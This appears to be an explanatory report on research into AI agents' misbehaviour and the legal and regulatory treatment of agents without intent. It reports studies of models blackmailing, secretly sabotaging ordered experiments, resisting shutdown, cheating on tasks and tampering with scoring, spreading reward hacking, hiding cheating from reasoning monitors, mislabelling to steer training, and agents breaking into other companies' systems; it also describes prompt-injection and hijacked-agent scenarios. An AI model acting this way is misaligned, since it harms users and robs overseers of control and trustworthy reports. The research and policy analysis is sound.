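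The advice examples also improved behaviour more on a broader assessment. For comparison, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

An engineer who tracked only the blackmail rate would have thought both remedies equally good. A supporter of propensity measurement could fairly reply that a wider set of tests showed the difference, and that running them required no theory of the cause. But the theory helped the team decide what to try. The evidence that the remedy works is also stronger than the evidence for the explanation, because a remedy can fix a problem that its absence did not cause.

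These rates are from older models. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model released from October 2025, starting with Haiku 4.5, to May 2026 scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 was the only other production model trained this way.

Newer models still misbehave in other ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues searched for new failures in simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In one simulation, an agent objected to an experiment its employer had ordered. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while ten other models never did so in a total of 200 runs. Several of those ten often intervened without permission but told the team. The researchers adjusted the scenario until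 they found failures, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model took unauthorised actions in simulated security tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the filters that would normally block such actions.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

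Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with an attempt to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, also from 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a similar experiment and found that unclear instructions were a simpler explanation than a desire to survive. The user had asked for both finished work and compliance with the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more.

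When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the shutdown took priority, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 in which they warned it that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time when the shutdown came only after the maths was finished. Two OpenAI models gave the same results in smaller samples. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without resistance put the rate of resistance below about 0.3% for that wording and task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might return in a modified experiment, and do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

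One critic commented below the post that the finding should not reassure anyone. The critic argued that shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, so an agent that resists it to finish its work is already reasoning in the way that worries people, and a clearer instruction fixes only one case. The answer was that a model might resist shutdown because of one particular task without having learned a general habit of preserving itself, and that the experiment is evidence only for this narrower tendency.

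*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* notes that Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several of which sometimes interfered with a shutdown to complete a simple task. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

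Knowing why an assistant resists helps the broker predict its behavior more than control it. If it resists in order to finish its work, it is most likely to do so when an urgent claim is half done, so that is the time to test it. But closing its mail account from outside works whether it is trying to finish a claim or to survive.

### How much researchers read into such results

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises such research for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls, testing vague theories and describing results in exaggerated language. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he had tried to teach sign language, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. AI researchers may similarly prompt the behaviour they are studying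 through the way they write a scenario. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A researcher could instruct a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the two, its wavering between a task and a shutdown command may show only that contradictory instructions confuse it. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone off stage.

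The actor comparison is a good reason to be cautious about predicting how an AI system will behave, and the finding that Claude behaved worse under other names fits it fairly well. The comparison is less reassuring about harm, because if an assistant plays a blackmailer while connected to a real mail server, someone still receives the threat.

They also anticipate the objection that a single alarming case is enough when the worst outcome would be catastrophic. They respond that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern can show which. Another objection is that the ability to scheme is dangerous even without the tendency. They accept that it creates some risk, but much less, because people can tell a fully compliant system what to do. Prompt injection weakens that answer, since a fully compliant assistant might also obey a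 stranger.

Better experiments are the most convincing reply to the complaint about controls. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and asked them whether that model had complied. The correct answer was always no. The researchers changed only what they told the judging model about how its answer would be used.

| Stated use of the label | Claude Mythos Preview, wrong labels | Claude Opus 4.8, wrong labels |
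|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" labels will train future models out of such behaviour | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" labels will do so | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence caused the difference in labels. This consequence also appears in some of the judges' written reasoning as the reason for the wrong label, and the experiment supports that explanation. The experiment is close to the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, and it is much harder to dismiss as an anecdote than a single dramatic transcript. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the results do not rank the models fairly.

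This matters if the broker uses a second model to review outgoing mail. A reviewer that learns its objections will be used to retrain the assistant may approve a message it should have stopped. Leaving that information out of its instructions may not prevent this. When the researchers removed the sentence about consequences, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance was more effective, cutting wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7% in the condition where honest labels would discourage refusals. But 75.6% of the model's responses then contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. The broker would need a rule for messages the reviewer declines to judge, such as holding them for a member of staff.

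### Counting how often agents cheat

Measuring a system's propensity to misbehave is a way to take such results seriously without inferring intent from them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives each model's average over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on scenarios that span 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

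A difference that large is useful to a buyer, whatever explains it, but the broker should still be careful in interpreting the average. Gemini 4 Neon's rate would be 8.0% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the second case, the agent would always cheat in an office whose work resembled those two scenarios.

In general, if situation i makes up a share wᵢ of the work, and the agent cheats in a proportion pᵢ of such cases, the overall rate is

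r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Suppose the assistant cheats on 1% of the enquiries it can answer honestly and on 50% of those it can't, perhaps because a document is missing. If 2% of the enquiries in the trial are unanswerable, the measured cheating rate is about 2%. In an office with poor records, where 20% are unanswerable, the same assistant cheats on about 11%. An engineer could have predicted this increase if she had measured the two kinds of enquiry separately, but she would first have needed to suspect that missing documents matter.

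The individual rates can change as well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's solution had been accepted. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had previously seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If the broker tests one assistant alone and then installs five that share their work, the test may greatly underestimate how often they cheat.

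A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.6 is among the models that scored zero on the blackmail test. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Neither result would have helped anyone predict the other.

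The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) raises the question of whether small cheats predict serious ones. There is some evidence that they can. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. It also reports that in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for answers to a security test.

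Nobody can yet turn a cheating rate of 0.8% into the probability of such an incident. An engineer would need to know whether the same tendency produces both. An agent that cheats because it pursues a good score by any available route should cheat wherever there is a score to gain, but one that cheats because of a quirk in one testing program may not cheat anywhere else. Predicting behavior that far beyond the tests therefore requires at least a modest theory of intent.

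### Evidence from written reasoning and from inside the model

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but it may leave out what matters for a theory of their intent. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which hints led models to change their answers, though the models often did not mention the hint in their written reasoning. They also cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed cheating. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

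The model could avoid the penalty by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning, so a monitor that counted admissions would have overstated any improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. The broker cannot inspect a supplier's training, but should ask whether it included such pressure before relying on a reasoning log. Even if it did not, a stated reason is only a hypothesis until someone changes the fact it refers to and sees whether the behaviour changes, as Lynch and colleagues did with their judges.

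Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model, which could in principle reveal its reasons even when it does not write them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda work on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, but their study of shutdown resistance relied on the model's written reasoning and on changes to its instructions.

A tool that reliably read a model's reasons from its internal activity would provide much of a theory of intent. The broker could still use a less reliable tool as an extra alarm, as long as the gateway's fixed limits stay in place.

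### Limited ability as a safeguard

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic published a broader risk report covering the period up to 15 July. That report raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A low rating may reflect good evidence about a model's goals, or it may reflect only that the model cannot yet do much damage.

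A simple calculation shows why the reason for a low estimate matters. The probability of a catastrophe that a model deliberately brings about is

P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Suppose nobody knows much about a model's goals, so the probability that it will try to cause harm could be anything up to 10%. If an attempt would succeed one time in 1,000, the risk of harm is at most 0.01%. If a more capable model would succeed half the time, the risk could be as high as 5%, even if its intentions are no worse.

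A model's limited ability protects people much as access control does, by limiting the damage it can do whatever it pursues. Unlike permissions, which an engineer chooses, this protection weakens somewhat with each more capable model. The developer can compensate by strengthening the limits outside the model, so that a harmful attempt is still unlikely to succeed, or by finding good evidence that the model is unlikely to make one.

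The probability of an attempt may also change. Bengio and colleagues argued that a system too weak to act openly on its own goals would have reason to hide them. If so, good behaviour by weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones, which could be more likely both to make an attempt and to succeed. The broker can limit this risk by giving a more capable assistant the same narrow permissions as the old one. An AI company that lets its agents modify their own monitoring software has no such fixed limit, so it has a much greater need to know what the agents are likely to attempt.

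## What laws and official guidance require

Legislators and courts have to set rules for agents before researchers can say why agents misbehave. They can draw on some experience with computer programs that traded shares and futures long before language models could use tools. Two US trading rules from 2010 treat intent in opposite ways.

### Two rules for automated trading

The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can send orders directly to a US stock exchange. Their systems must check each order before it goes out and reject any that exceeds preset credit or capital limits, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control. The limits apply whether an order comes from a fraudster, a typing error or forgotten code like Knight Capital's. Inspectors can find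 a broker in breach before it has lost any money, because the rule requires it to have working controls.

The Dodd-Frank Act bans spoofing in futures markets, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone fills it. Cancelling is otherwise legal, and automated traders do it constantly, often because the price has moved. An honest order and a spoof can therefore look identical in the exchange's records, and the difference is what the trader intended when placing the order.

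In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted of this crime. In 2011, he had hired a programmer to write two trading programs. When Coscia wanted to sell a few contracts at slightly above the market price, the programs placed a small order to sell and several much larger orders to buy, which made demand appear to rise. Once the price had risen and the small order had sold, the programs cancelled the large ones, all within a fraction of a second. They then did the reverse to buy contracts cheaply. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

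In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld Coscia's conviction. Coscia argued that his large orders were genuine because anyone quick enough could have traded against them. His programmer had testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The trading programs cancelled those orders after a set time, when the small order had sold, or when someone began to fill a large one. On one exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of the large ones.

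The court attributed the intent to Coscia and did not need to consider what the programs were pursuing. His instructions to the programmer were strong evidence, but there may be no such instructions when a program learns from experience. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed, without being asked, "pump-and-dump" strategies of driving up a price and then selling. If a program learned to spoof in the same way, prosecutors might not find anyone who had planned to cancel the orders.

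An engineer could apply the test that Ward and colleagues proposed by running such a program in a simulated market where the price was going to rise anyway. If the program then stopped placing large orders, that would be good evidence that its goal had been to move the price, but the ban requires a person's intent. The market access rule might not help either, because each decoy order can be within every limit on credit and size.

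### Risky agents without intentions

If liability depends on intent, a company might escape it by giving the work to a program that has none, such as the learned spoofer. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should treat AI programs as agents that create risks but lack intentions, and hold the people behind them responsible.

Ayres and Balkin would use two methods that courts already apply to people. The first is to ascribe intent. If someone acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow, US courts treat them as having intended it. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to judge people's conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what they were thinking.

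Ascribed intent is quite different from a machine goal. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, he does not intend to destroy the car under Ward and colleagues' definition. A court that ascribes intent would say that he does, because he knew the car would burn. This may be a fair way to decide who pays for the car, but it would not help anyone predict what Bob will do next.

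Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, Ayres and Balkin would apply a different test to an AI program: whether the people who designed, maintained and used it acted reasonably. Where the law sets a stricter standard than reasonableness, that standard would apply to programs as it does to people. For example, a firm that uses an AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would owe them the highest standard of care. A firm would therefore not reduce its duties by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

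US courts sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose. A person is careless if they omit a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose the insurance broker's assistant misdirects 15 files a year at an average cost of $500, for an expected loss of $7,500. If a $2,000 address check would prevent nearly all of these mistakes, a broker who does without it is probably careless.

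This calculation requires a measured propensity but no account of the assistant's goals. Such an account may still matter when nobody has measured P for the situation in which the harm occurred. The court then has to decide what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which depends partly on what was known about how such agents behave.

### Why the law sometimes requires intent

According to Ayres and Balkin, the best reasons for requiring intent are to protect human liberty and to avoid discouraging innocent or valuable conduct. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Otherwise people might keep quiet about public affairs for fear of making an honest mistake. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that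 the speaker had some awareness that the messages were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people unsure where the legal line falls may censor themselves.

Ayres and Balkin reply that current programs have no personal autonomy or political liberty to protect, and do not withhold speech for fear of a lawsuit. They also argue that the rights of people who want to read what an AI writes do not justify a subjective standard, since courts do not excuse a malicious libel just because some readers wanted to see it.

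Liability can still deter the companies that supply the programs. A supplier liable for every false statement might block all answers about living people, including accurate ones that readers need. Ayres and Balkin partly avoid this problem by proposing a negligence standard for defamation. The supplier would have to test its model, filter harmful output and warn users, but would not have to pay for every error that got through.

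Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed something similar for financial markets in December 2023. Their bill, which Congress did not pass, would have made people strictly liable for certain AI-related breaches of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. If a firm's program had learned to manipulate share prices, a prosecutor or regulator would not have needed to find a person who planned the manipulation, and the firm would have had to show what it did to prevent it.

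### If an AI can have intentions after all

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan rejects Ayres and Balkin's premise. He holds that an agent able to pursue ends in service of its goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. But he agrees that courts should mainly ask whether the people who made and released the model took reasonable care.

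He objects to making developers automatically liable for their models' carelessness, as employers often are for their employees'. Suppose a developer wants to keep a powerful hacking tool from criminals. It could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could have people and software outside the model check each user's identity. Security engineers recommend external controls like these checks, but if courts judged the model's own care, the developer would have a reason to prefer training even where the checks worked better.

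The ordinary law of negligence also has gaps, which Ramakrishnan calls "remedial black holes". If a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent defrauds a stranger to do it, the stranger usually has no claim in negligence, because the law generally does not compensate people for purely financial losses unless they have a special relationship with the defendant. Ramakrishnan compares the agent to an escaped parrot that seems to give share tips. A listener who loses money by following the tips cannot sue the parrot's owner, even if the owner should have foreseen the loss. The usual rule treats the two cases alike, although most people would think them very different.

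He proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or crime if a comparable human did the same. He would also let a jury consider a claim without separate evidence of what the developer did wrong if the agent's behaviour closely resembled an intentional wrong, or if the agent clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

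Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage research into misbehaviour. If a developer's own tests show that its agent sometimes commits fraud, an injured customer can use them as evidence, so a developer that never ran the tests is harder to sue. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to ensure that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt. This matters for a theory of intent because developers control much of the evidence such a theory would need.

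### Punishing a program

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss whether criminal law should punish an AI itself when nobody behind it has been careless or malicious. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project's program, which received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a Swiss gallery displayed. The Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the Ecstasy.

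Someone had given that program money and sent it to the marketplace. Abbott and Sarch also imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms. It starts with one ordinary online shop, learns that other sites are cheaper and that people use the word "necessities" more broadly, and eventually buys Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call cases like this "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine in effect commits the crime and no identifiable person is criminally to blame.

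Abbott and Sarch think the idea of punishing a program can be made coherent, despite the common objection that it makes no more sense than hitting a computer that has crashed. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds of their own, by attributing employees' mental states to them, and some offences require no guilty mind. In principle, courts could also develop tests for an AI's own equivalent of a guilty mind. Punishment might deter future harm and express society's condemnation.

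They nevertheless conclude that it is not justified, because it could confuse people about what AI systems are, harm innocent people connected with the AI, and create pressure to give AI systems rights. Modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. This conclusion fits the shopping program well, because a court can order a company to pay for the damage and require a list of permitted products without deciding whether the program had a guilty mind.

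### Is it enough to hold people responsible?

Arbel and colleagues think that securing or regulating a dangerous system that can act through software doesn't require a theory of its intent. In their example, a user in 2030 lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the contractor's network.

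The law would first need what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, a way to trace each agent's actions to a responsible person or company. Investigators need this for the same reason that banks must know who their customers are. It requires registers and reliable records but no theory of the agents' goals.

Arbel and colleagues make the more controversial claim that the law must also give AI agents incentives of their own. They compare an AI's owner to Walmart when one of its employees commits murder. Walmart may be liable if it encouraged the crime or hired carelessly, but often it could not have known what the employee was planning. The employee did know, and could have chosen not to kill. Arbel and colleagues argue that users and developers will likewise be unable to foresee or watch every decision an agent makes, so the law will sometimes have to deter the agent directly.

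That requires "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Every official act would carry a digital certificate, so a court could trace it to the company and its owners. The AIs in charge would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and damages would reduce both, so they would have reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would eventually run out of resources.

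Arbel and colleagues argue convincingly that supervision has limits, but their remedy rests on untested predictions. It assumes that agents will develop goals stable enough for a fine to influence. Experiments on current models give mixed evidence, since a model that never blackmailed anyone in one test cheated in most attempts at another. Competition might eventually favour A-corps with coherent goals, but a badly run one could do a lot of damage before it went bankrupt.

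A fine also cannot take more than a company has. An A-corp with $10,000 that could cause $10 million of damage has little more to lose from a disaster than from a small accident. An agent must also control resources before a court can threaten to take them away, and controlling them gives it more ways to cause harm. Withholding money from the insurance broker's assistant would be safer. The proposal may be more useful for agents that already run businesses with little supervision, since narrow limits would defeat their purpose.

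### What the statutes depend on

Legislators have mostly avoided deciding whether an AI can intend anything. The table compares three important instruments in California and the European Union.

| Instrument | Status | What the duty depends on | How it deals with conduct that no human mind directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding, through national laws | A defect that causes certain kinds of damage | Asks how safe people are entitled to expect the product to be |
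| California's SB 53 | Binding on developers of frontier models, with the fullest duties for large ones | The risk of a catastrophic outcome | Asks whether some conduct would be a crime if a human had done it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but helps providers show that they comply with the binding AI Act | Risks to society, partly judged from a model's propensities | Compares a model's conduct with the legal duties of a person in a similar position |

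#### A defective product

The current text of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. A correction published in May 2026 confirms that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

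An injured person must normally prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not intent or carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. They must presume a defect if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption.

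This helps people injured by an agent whose behaviour nobody can explain. The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability on the grounds that a third party contributed to the damage. If an assistant is defective because it obeys instructions hidden in emails, its maker cannot pay the victim less because an attacker wrote those instructions.

The directive defines a product broadly but covers only some losses. It compensates losses that individuals suffer through death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have claimed under it for its customers' booking records. If the directive had applied, the developer who lost part of a personal website in July might have had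 a claim, though a court could have reduced the compensation because the developer had connected the agent to the live database. If the broker's assistant sends a medical file to a stranger, the data is neither destroyed nor corrupted, so the customer would probably have to rely on data-protection law.

An account of an agent's goals could still matter to a manufacturer's defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. If training gave an assistant a harmful goal that no available test could reveal, the manufacturer might use this defence, but that would become harder once researchers had published a reliable test.

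The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

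#### A crime without a criminal

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. These duties apply before anyone has been hurt. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

The incident must also be of a particular kind. One kind that Ramakrishnan quotes is conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that either is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. New York's RAISE Act, as he quotes it, uses a similar comparison for crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

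The comparison avoids the claim that a model can commit a crime, but it doesn't remove intent completely. A human who sends money to the wrong account is a thief if they intended to steal it, but not if they misread the account number. If an agent makes the same transfer, someone has to decide which of these humans to compare it with, and that may require some idea of why the agent did it. The difficulty is smaller for SB 53's framework duty than it would be in a criminal trial, because a developer can plan for large unauthorised transfers of either kind.

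SB 53's incident-reporting rules come closer to a duty about goals. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A record that an agent switched off a monitor may not show whether the agent was deceiving anyone, because it might have done so to free up memory. To tell the difference, the developer may need an experiment that changes one fact at a time.

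#### Propensities and who watches them

Under the EU's code of practice, providers of the most capable general-purpose models are to consider a model's propensities, such as deception, misalignment with human intent, resistance to having its goals changed, and "lawlessness". The code describes a lawless model as one that acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties of a person in a similar position. This standard is objective, like the one Ayres and Balkin favour, but some of the other propensities explicitly involve goals. A provider can record that a model resisted a change in its instructions without knowing why, but not knowing why makes it harder to predict whether the model will resist again in a new situation.

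The code also addresses who is in charge, a question that Carlucci and colleagues found public documents often left open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. None of these requirements depends on the model's goals, though the staff may well need to study those goals.

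Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are binding. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats recent incidents at AI companies as the first test of how the EU will enforce its rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' systems and that the EU's AI Office is looking into these incidents, though lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies in early December, and that formal proceedings could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

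The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this duty covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but may not cover future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that tries and fails to break into a hospital's systems might therefore cause no reportable incident, although the attempt would be valuable evidence of what it might do next. A duty based on outcomes is easier to apply, but regulators may learn about a dangerous tendency only after it has caused harm.

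### What the agencies advise

Official guidance covers a system's goals in more detail than most binding law does. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies published guidance that lists five groups of risks: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. To illustrate privilege risks, the agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the changes were made from the agent's own account.

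The behaviour risks include goal misalignment, strategic deception and abilities that the designers did not expect. An agent might, for example, hide a security weakness instead of reporting it. The agencies recommend testing for loopholes, checking whether an agent does what it says it will do, and monitoring for "goal drift" by comparing its active objectives with an approved description. This monitoring should detect an assistant whose task has changed from answering customers to collecting their data. It may miss a goal that training produced and nobody wrote down, because the assistant's stated objective would still match the approved one.

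The agencies do not expect organisations to solve that problem before protecting themselves. Until methods and standards improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. They also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, which would provide much of the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues want. Their strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive material, which would rule out letting the broker's assistant read medical files.

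In January, US officials had asked for evidence on the same issues. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concerns agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It distinguishes three sources of danger: hostile data, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and uncompromised models that still behave harmfully. Its examples of the last are models that exploit loopholes in their instructions or "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". The officials were therefore treating an agent's own goals as a possible security problem, even without an attacker.

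Most of the questions that follow are about practical controls. NIST asks how to restrict where an agent can act, undo its unwanted actions, monitor it and decide when it needs a person's approval. It also asks where established cybersecurity practices may be unsuitable for agents. NIST does not ask directly how to discover what a model is pursuing, although an answer about assessing risks could cover it. Comments closed on 9 March.

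Neither document creates a legal duty. The request only invited comments, and the six agencies' guidance carries a notice that it is general material and not legal advice. Such guidance can still affect a lawsuit because it helps show which risks and precautions a careful business should have known about. A broker who gave an assistant write access to any inbox after May 2026, despite the agencies' warning about such permissions, would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage.
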